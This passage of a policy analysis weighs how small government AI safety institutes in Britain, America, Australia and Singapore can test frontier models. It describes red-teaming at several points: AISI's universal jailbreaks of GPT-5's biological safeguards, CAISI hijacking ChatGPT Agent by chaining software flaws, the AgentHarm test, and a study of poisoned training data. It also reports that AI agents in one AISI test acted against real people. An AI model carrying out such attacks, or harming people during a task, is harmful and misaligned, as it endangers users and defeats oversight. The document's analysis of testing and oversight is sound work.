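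| Chaney | Up to A$100 million | Test models early, attract leading researchers, help shape global standards | Up to 250 |

Only the first plan and the bottom of Good Ancestors' range are small. The institute had just A$3.5 million in its first financial year, as Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget*. On the same assumption, that would pay for about nine posts. Singapore's institute has about A$11 million a year, according to Weatherall (2026) in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*.

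Chaney argued that the UK could test Anthropic's Mythos model, and Australia could not, because the UK funded its institute 16 times as generously as Australia did. Money probably helped, but it did not stop the US government from delaying British access five months later. A$100 million a year would buy Australia much better tests, but it could not guarantee access to models.

For comparison, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged American centre with its own high-security computing. It would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

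### AISI's first year

AISI was once a small team itself. When its first chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, the science ministry had one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the secretary of state. By May 2024, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

Their first published results covered five public models, which they tested in April 2024. The models roughly matched people with PhD-level training on more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions. Several solved hacking puzzles meant for school pupils but struggled with university-level ones. Two could complete short tasks on their own, such as simple programming problems, but not tasks that required longer plans. Even basic tricks got past the safeguards of all five. The team had also tested one frontier model before its release.

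The researchers were also good at elicitation. The AI Security Institute reported that its agents put it among the top three teams on GAIA, a public test for general AI assistants.

| Area | What AISI could test by May 2024 | What it did after it grew |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Short hacking puzzles | Full attacks on simulated company networks |
| Biology and chemistry | Written questions | Biosecurity red teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic |
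| Safeguards | Basic tricks | Searches that found new universal jailbreaks |
| Training | Nothing published | A large study of poisoned training data with Anthropic |

The later work needed more people mainly because it took longer. A researcher can write a hacking puzzle in days, but building a realistic company network takes several engineers months, and somebody then has to maintain it.

Sustained testing sometimes mattered more than team size. AISI's December 2025 trends report, as summarised by hey.paris, found that success on a set of cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. AISI could measure that rise because it had kept testing for two years. Three people could track a similar trend by running the same tests on every leading open-weight model, though they would miss the newest closed models.

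Another country should not expect 30 people to achieve as much in a year. AISI started with £100 million, the prime minister's support, and research directors whom the companies already respected. For a ministry team of ten with none of these, reaching AISI's May 2024 standard in two years would be a good result. By then the same tests would also be less informative, since evaluators learn nothing about a model that can take over a network by giving it a puzzle for school pupils.

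### What small institutes have produced

The American centre shows how quickly a small team can publish useful tests. It signed access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and published evaluations of one new model from each within four months. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes the results. The centre tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyber, software development and safeguards, and compared it with three other models. Claude had improved in every area, but publicly known jailbreaks still got past its safeguards. OpenAI's o1 was better than the comparison models in some areas and worse in others. The centre did this work jointly with AISI, which helps explain how it covered so much.

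According to NIST, the centre tested four Chinese models in 2026, most recently GLM-5.3. All four are open-weight, so any government with the staff and computing power could have tested them too.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 still came out in July, so the pause was not complete. But in August, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) complained that the centre was refusing to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content.

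Singapore probably has the best record among states without a frontier developer. It led joint tests, built the Moonshot platform, and in late 2024 ran a challenge in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four models. The challenge suited a small institute because it depended on knowledge of the region's languages and stereotypes that larger institutes lacked.

Japan's institute has concentrated on guidance. In September 2024 it published one guide to red teaming and another that sets out ten aspects of a system to evaluate, from harmful output to data quality. Canada's institute has mostly funded university research. This work is useful, but it doesn't show whether either institute could check a developer's claim within two weeks.

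Australia's institute is too new for a firm judgment. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) planned to start bringing in staff in December 2025, the month after the announcement. In a July 2026 speech, *AI Safety Forum*, assistant minister Andrew Charlton said the institute had started testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month of operations. He did not name the models or give results.

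The institute's first publication, released in August about nine months after the announcement, was a report on what can go wrong when AI agents from different organisations interact. The department commissioned it from the non-profit Gradient Institute, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026). Charlton compared the problem to city traffic, where every driver can obey the rules and still end up in a jam. The subject was a sensible choice because few other institutes had covered it and the work did not depend on early access to models. But until the institute publishes a test of its own, outsiders cannot tell how good its testing is.

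### One test in one week

Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, is free for anyone to use and change, and comes with more than 100 ready-made tests. A test in Inspect has three main parts, a set of tasks, a solver that gives the model its instructions and tools, and a scorer that marks the result. A team can swap in a different model without changing the rest of the test. Inspect also logs each run with its settings, so two institutes that get different scores can look for the cause. Such logs would have saved time in investigating Singapore's maths score in the 2024 pilot.

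One of the ready-made tests is AgentHarm, which researchers at AISI and the security company Gray Swan published with others in 2024. It tests whether an AI agent will do harmful jobs, such as finding someone who sells forged passports. The agent's tools are imitations, so a message it sends reaches nobody, and the team does not need the containment that a hacking test requires. The public version has 176 harmful tasks (44 jobs, each worded four ways) and a harmless version of each task.

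Two people could repeat the test on a new open-weight model in a working week:

- On Monday they install the software, rent access to the model and try ten tasks to check that the tools work.
- On Tuesday they run all 352 tasks three times, or 1,056 runs. At two minutes a run, with ten running at once, this takes about three and a half hours. At 10 cents a run it costs about $106.
- On Wednesday each of them marks the same 60 logs by hand and compares the marks with those of the automatic scorer.
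- On Thursday they repeat the harmful tasks with a well-known jailbreak added to the instructions.
- On Friday they write two pages for the minister.

The harmless tasks show whether a low score on the harmful ones means the model is safe or merely weak. If it completes 20 per cent of the harmful tasks and 80 per cent of the harmless ones, its safeguards probably explain most of the difference. If it completes 20 per cent of both, it may be bad at using tools, and a more capable model with the same training could be dangerous.

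The two officials should treat the refusal rate as probably less precise than the number of tasks suggests. If the model refuses 80 per cent of the 176 tasks, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, assuming the tasks are independent. But the tasks are 44 jobs, each worded four ways, and the four wordings of a job are likely to get similar answers. If all four always got the same answer, the sample would in effect be 44 tasks and the margin would be about 12 points. Running each task three times does not fix this, because it adds no new jobs.

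AgentHarm has been public for two years, so developers may have trained their models to refuse these particular jobs. The team can spend a second week writing 20 new ones, set in its own country and language. An Australian team might ask the agent to impersonate the tax office, for example. If the model refuses far fewer of the new jobs, its score on the public test overstated how often it refuses harmful jobs. The team could also offer the new jobs to larger institutes in return for their help.

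### Where a small team is fragile

A small team can collapse when one or two people leave. If each post is empty one-seventh of the time, as the earlier staffing estimate assumed, a team of three has everyone in place on only 63 per cent of days, though it has at least two people on 94 per cent.

Technical work can continue when a leader leaves. The American centre published its Kimi K3 assessment with AISI three days after Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the centre's director, Chris Fall, was resigning. Losing the only engineer who knows how to run the tests would have been much worse. A team can prepare for this by keeping its tests in shared software, having a second person run each one at least twice a year, and arranging for a partner institute to lend someone in an emergency.

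Limited coverage of biology and cyber is harder to fix, because open tools are weakest in the most dangerous areas. AISI did not publish its 600 questions on chemistry and biology. A small team can download public multiple-choice questions on these subjects, but they are a poor substitute for laboratory studies.

Supporters reply that the specialists already exist elsewhere in government. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the Australian institute's partners as including the Australian Signals Directorate, which defends government networks, and CSIRO, the national science agency. The argument is stronger for cybersecurity than for other fields, because people who attack and defend networks every day can quickly learn to judge a simulated network. But in a real emergency, the directorate's staff will be busy with their own networks when the team needs them, so a promise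 to release them is of little use unless it guarantees a specific number of days.

Critics also worry that a small team will depend on people from the companies it judges. Charlton rightly mentioned the former Google DeepMind staff among the Australian institute's experts as a strength, but it is harder for a team of three to keep such people from assessing their former employer's models. If only one member comes from any given company, the other two can read that company's reports, though if one of them resigned, only one reader would be left.

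Shared habits may be a bigger problem than loyalty. People who have spent years in the same small field can agree on a practice that outsiders would question, such as the open internet access in AISI's July 2026 tests. A small team should therefore hire at least one person from another safety profession. Australia has done this by appointing Paul Salmon, who studies how accidents happen in complex systems, to lead its research on safety science.

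Finally, ministers can ignore the team. Robodebt is a warning here too. In 2014 lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet left out the problem. Asking more good questions would not have helped unless ministers had seen the answers.

It helps if the experts are close to those in power. In 2023 the British ministry's only AI researcher worked directly for the secretary of state. By the time AISI published its trends report, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But such access depends on personal trust and may end with the next election.

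A team can also advise more than one part of government. The Australian institute advises regulators as well as ministers, so if a minister ignores a warning about a medical chatbot, the medical products regulator may still act on it under its own legal powers.

Legal protection would last longer. hey.paris argues that the American institute lost its original mission because it existed only at the government's discretion, and wants Australia to establish its own institute in law. In 2025, Brookings asked Congress to do the same for the American institute. But a law that only creates an institute would not have prevented the reported order to stop publishing. The law would also need to require the institute to publish its results by a deadline, except for material that would help an attacker, and to send parliament a list of anything it withheld. For advice that has to stay secret, the law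 could require officials to attach the team's unedited summary to any cabinet paper on the subject.

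## Is anything short of frontier-grade capacity regulatory theatre?

Even a legally protected team may be so far behind the developers that its work is regulatory theatre, meaning oversight that looks like control but does not change what developers do. One complaint behind this accusation is that a body without frontier-grade staff, computing and access cannot know enough, which more money might fix. The other is that the body may know enough but cannot make anyone act, in which case more money would only pay for more reports that developers and ministers can ignore.

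### Whether a small body can know enough

In 2023, before AISI opened, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that the UK should do this work at full scale or not at all. It proposed a national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel, that would test advanced models, study how to control them and eventually act as the "brain" of a UK regulator and later an international one.

Researchers keep discovering new abilities in existing models and have no theory that predicts them. The think tank therefore argued that a regulator must do research to find out what it is regulating, and cannot just write a rulebook once and send out inspectors to apply it. That research requires first-rate scientists, freedom from ordinary civil service rules, and enough security to hold dangerous models. The proposal cited Google DeepMind's earlier budget of about £1 billion a year for scale, and said that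 funding nothing would be better than funding a laboratory too small to matter globally.

AISI got much of this, including technical leaders and flexible pay, for far less money. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story, reports £360 million in total government backing. AISI's annual budget of about £60 million ($80 million) is 6 per cent of DeepMind's old budget. A testing body can manage with much less than DeepMind because it doesn't have to build models.

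AISI still lacks frontier-grade access. Its researchers do not learn how companies train their best models, which makes it harder to predict what dangerous abilities a model might have. If anything short of frontier-grade capacity is theatre, then AISI and every smaller institute are theatre. That standard is too strict to help a finance ministry decide what to fund.

The American centre, then called CAISI, found a serious fault with far less money than AISI had. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's testers examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, in July 2025. They found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer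 systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

That work took people who understood both ordinary hacking and AI agents, but it did not take a laboratory on DeepMind's scale. Some questions need more, though not always more staff. The Tony Blair Institute wanted Sentinel to judge when superintelligent abilities were likely to arrive within two years. METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic addressed part of that problem with the equivalent of two and a half people, but it required the company's internal records, which a government could still lack after hiring 200 researchers.

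### Whether findings matter without legal power

*Safety first?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies data and AI, criticised "testing without teeth". AISI was then six months old, and three of the four major developers had reportedly not given it the access it had requested to their latest models before release. Even a cooperative company could let AISI test one version and later sell another with weaker safeguards. AISI could not block a release or require more tests. The institute compared this to testing new drugs by standards that the drug company alone had set, and concluded that testing is only meaningful if a regulator can keep a product off the market.

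Two years later, the group, one of AISI's sharper critics, was more positive. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises a July 2026 report in which the group credited AISI with world-class technical capacity. The group still found AISI dependent on companies' cooperation and disconnected from regulatory action, and called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release.

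British members of parliament share that worry. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of a legal right to access models and the lack of a power to stop dangerous development. Most evaluation bodies elsewhere also lack powers to act on their findings.

Giving AISI those powers might reduce its access. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that becoming a regulator would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted, independent technical body. A separate regulator could act on AISI's findings instead, but companies might share less with AISI if it quickly passed everything they showed it to the regulator.

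In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht goes further and doubts that middle powers can influence frontier development at all, even with laws. He wrote for AI safety campaigners, but his argument also applies to ministries. He says foreign technology rules worked best when few politicians were paying attention. Mid-level officials could agree on technical requirements, and companies had adapted before anyone objected, as with the EU's data protection law. He argues that AI is now too prominent for this. A developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can ask the US government to take its side, and European governments fear retaliation. A middle power that fights anyway uses up scarce influence and gains little.

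Leicht would rather these countries prepare for AI's effects at home, with defences against criminals and terrorists and a plan in case profits and jobs move to American companies. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

Events since January have partly supported Leicht. In June a US export order cut off allied users from two Anthropic models until 1 July, a move the University of Surrey called unprecedented. In September the US government held up British testing for 17 days. By November the EU had demanded information from developers but had not publicly ordered any of them to change a model.

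There are also good reasons to doubt Leicht's conclusion. He himself calls the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice "a very effective implementation tool". Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so developers would find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to build a separate European version. They also note that the published evidence does not yet settle whether Leicht's sceptical case is right. And Leicht is mainly concerned with forcing unwilling companies to act, whereas British and American testers have prompted changes to OpenAI's products without the power to compel them, because OpenAI wanted their help.

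The work Leicht recommends also needs experts. A government that pays for defences has to know which attacks new models make easier, and a hospital adopting a model needs someone who can interpret its test results. His argument is a good reason to assign specialists to hospitals and banks before assigning them to test unreleased models.

Leicht has since gone much further, suggesting in an interview with Reed that allied middle powers build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, more than 1,500 times AISI's budget. Owning such models would give these countries economic leverage, which even an excellent testing programme cannot provide.

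### Four tests for theatre

An outsider can check whether an institute's work is regulatory theatre without knowing its budget or computing capacity. The table lists four questions to ask, along with evidence that can make an institute look more effective than it is.

| Question | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the body publish its findings? | Regular reports on named models, with methods and limits | General guidance, or a report only when the news is good |
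| Do models change because of its work? | The body repeats its attack after the fix and the attack fails | The developer thanks the body for its feedback |
| Can it report bad news? | A finding that embarrasses its own government or a company it depends on | A finding about a foreign rival |
| Would any decision differ without it? | An official or company names the finding that changed the plan | A minister quotes the body in support of an existing plan |

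A body doesn't have to meet all four criteria for every model. A finding about a nerve agent may have to stay secret, and a developer has nothing to fix if a test finds no fault. But if a body can't point to a good example of meeting any of the four after two or three years, the accusation of theatre is probably fair.

### The faults AISI found in GPT-5

AISI's work on GPT-5 is the best-documented case of a government body without legal powers changing a frontier model. In May 2025, AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse to find universal jailbreaks, and it continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

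OpenAI gave the testers much more access than an ordinary account provides. They could use prototypes of unreleased safeguards and versions of the model with some protections removed, and read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for dangerous requests. OpenAI also disabled its system for banning accounts, so the testers could keep attacking after an ordinary user would have been banned. AISI and OpenAI met about once a week, and AISI attacked again after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response to earlier attacks.

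AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product changes, some to better policy enforcement, and some to further training of the software that detects dangerous requests. AISI also found configuration errors that let harmful material into or out of the product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI fixed some of them.

CEPA, a think tank, says that OpenAI fixed all of the vulnerabilities before GPT-5's release. But in its own account, OpenAI does not say how many it fixed before launch or whether any remained open. It reports that AISI could still find universal attacks towards the end of the main testing period, though only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many moderation flags.

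Those flags are valuable because an attacker has to experiment. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of triggering a ban and the attacker needs 100 attempts, the chance of finishing on one account is 0.95^100, or 0.6 per cent. An attacker with many accounts would do better, so the protection depends partly on whether OpenAI can link accounts that belong to the same person.

The main weakness in the evidence is that OpenAI wrote the account and had an interest in reporting a good outcome. The account reports AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger, and the repeated attacks gave AISI a sound basis for that view. The British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also credits AISI's relationships with helping to fix vulnerabilities before wide use, but the government has an interest in saying so.

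AISI could settle much of this without revealing any attack. It could publish three numbers for each model: how many serious faults it reported, how many it could no longer reproduce at release, and how many remained. A foreign health ministry would learn more from "14 reported, 11 closed, 3 open" than from the word "strengthened", and the developer would have a reason to close the last three. In spring 2026, AISI's testers got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. In a New York Times story republished by The Star, their leader, Xander Davies, said companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". Such reports are useful, but they do not confirm a fix unless AISI also repeats the attack.

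GPT-5 is a fairly easy test because stopping a bioweapon jailbreak is also in OpenAI's interest. A harder test would be a fault that took six months to fix while a rival was about to release a competing model. OpenAI's account mentions no delay to either launch, and AISI could not have ordered one. The government never intended AISI to make such decisions. techUK (2024), a trade association, explained early on that the institute's results would inform companies' release decisions but would not approve or block them.

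### Bad news and prime ministers

UK AISI has published bad news about itself, disclosing that AI agents in one of its tests acted against real people in July 2026. OpenAI says AISI told it on 3 August, six days after the alert, that an OpenAI model was among those involved. Admitting the failure could have hurt AISI's reputation and its access to models. However, AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders cannot tell how much other bad news there is.

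The AI Security Institute (2026) gave its most prominent warning in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, which his office published the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems. It also said that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it called this highly uncertain.

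Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee and proposed four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks, independent verification, and using AI for good. Verification might include placing independent experts inside AI companies. He wants a global agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without AISI. In the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister credits AISI, but also conversations with other leaders and with AI companies, some of which had told him governments needed to intervene. Byrne's committee had set out many of the same principles two weeks earlier, and Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. The letter probably affected the timing and tone of his announcement more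 than its direction.

AISI's tests of Mythos Preview in April may also have had little influence on the decisions that followed, since New Zealand issued much the same security advice without testing the model. The evidence for AISI's influence is stronger with GPT-5, because OpenAI describes specific changes that followed specific reports.

### CAISSI and the White House

The American centre, now called CAISSI, has also changed products, as the ChatGPT Agent case shows. But outsiders can no longer easily see what it finds. In November 2026 ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre had no permanent director, so the head of its parent institute was acting director.

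Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to President Trump could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

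Both effects are possible at once. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them, so official American tests could affect who received a model and when. CAISI's role is unclear. If it did the testing, it may have gained influence over important decisions in the same months that its work stopped being visible to the public.

There is no public evidence that anyone has changed one of the centre's findings, but a foreign ministry has no good way to check. If the centre publishes nothing about a new American model, it may have found no fault, may not have tested the model, or may have found a fault that the White House preferred to keep quiet. American car safety officials avoid this problem by publishing their crash-test data, which makes a weak result hard to hide.

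The centre still issued draft guidance in November, but guidance does not show whether it can report bad news about a particular company. Its best-known model reports of 2026 were on Chinese systems, which an American administration has little reason to protect. A critical report on a leading American model would be more convincing evidence of independence.

### Whether size or independence matters more

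In a simplified model, the share of serious faults that a body makes public is the share it finds multiplied by the share of those it is free to report. Suppose a large institute finds 60 per cent of serious faults but can report only one in five of those it finds, while a small institute finds 25 per cent and can report nine in ten. The large institute reveals 12 per cent of all serious faults and the small one reveals 22.5 per cent. Spending enough to raise the large institute's detection rate to 80 per cent would increase its share to only 16 per cent, whereas letting it report half of what it finds would increase it to 30 per cent on its original budget.

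The figures are invented, and an institute that never publishes can still help developers learn about their models. CAISI reported the ChatGPT Agent flaws privately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But governments with no access of their own depend most on publication.

The comparison between the two institutes is also imperfect, because CAISSI has about one-eighth of AISI's budget and has lost staff as well as its director. A shortage of people may explain some of its silence. But officials had reportedly told it in June to pause its public reports, and more engineers would not have changed that instruction. For a small state, protecting a team's freedom to report is therefore probably a better first investment than doubling its size, and it is much cheaper.

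Money becomes more important once a team can report freely, because a team of three still can't find a fault that takes months of specialist work to uncover.

A body needs independence from companies as well as from ministers. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his early stake in Anthropic after he joined. The Star reports that the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion, so the sale could have cost him a great deal. Requiring such sales adds almost nothing to an institute's budget, though it may put off some candidates.

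### How symbolic oversight can do harm

A weak test can leave people worse off if it makes them less careful. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a serious fault, and hospitals that run their own trials catch half of these, so five faulty models get into use. A new government institute then tests all 100 models and catches three of the faulty ones. If hospitals keep running their trials, they catch half of the remaining seven, and on average 3.5 faulty models get through. But if they stop their trials because the government has tested the models, seven get through, two more than before the institute existed.

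Passing the institute's test would mean little. Of the 97 models that pass, seven (7.2 per cent) are faulty, compared with 10 per cent before any test. A hospital would probably keep its trials going if it saw those two figures, but it might not if it saw only a government logo. Testing an early version makes this worse, because the hospital may be buying a model the institute has never seen.

Developers can also use a weak institute's tests to make their products look better tested than they are. OpenAI lists "increasing adoption of AI" among the benefits of its work with the two institutes. That is a legitimate benefit, since safer products deserve more customers, but a company could get the same benefit from a superficial test. An institute can make this harder by publishing what it could not examine and requiring any company that mentions the test to mention those limits too.

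Governments can also use it as cover. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the British government's admission that AI would eventually need legislation. Two and a half years later, parliament's committee found that there was still no legal right to test models. AISI's good relations with companies may have made a law seem less urgent. This is only a suspicion, because the law might equally have stalled without AISI, as AI laws have in other countries. The current American arrangement is easier to criticise. According to ABC News, Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact in September, and by early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor their compliance.

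### Building up a weak body in a crisis

Defenders of small institutes reply that in an emergency a government can quickly strengthen a weak body but cannot quickly create one. An existing team has contacts at the companies, test software that works, and people who can interview new recruits. If other countries adopt Burnham's idea of independent experts inside AI companies, Britain already employs some people who could do the job, while a country without a team would have to recruit them first.

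AISI's own history supports this reply. Going from one AI researcher in the science ministry to more than 30 at AISI took 11 months. That is very fast for a government, but longer than the four to seven months open-weight models have tended to take to catch up with closed ones on hacking. A country that began hiring when a dangerous closed model appeared would probably still be hiring when anyone could download its equivalent.

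The 11-person team described earlier, with the computing to test 12 models, costs about £2.1 million a year. If the chance of an AI emergency in any given year is 10 per cent, the team pays for itself as insurance if its head start would save at least £21 million in an emergency (£2.1 million ÷ 0.1). For a country with a combined total of 200 hospitals, water companies and power companies, that is about £105,000 each, which is not much compared with the cost of a serious cyberattack.

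This argument has limits. CAISSI shows that a government can weaken an institute in a few months as well as strengthen it. A team that spends its quiet years writing principles may have no working tests when an emergency comes. The team is worth funding as insurance only if it keeps practising on new models. A minister can check this by asking once a year to see its latest test and the faults it found.
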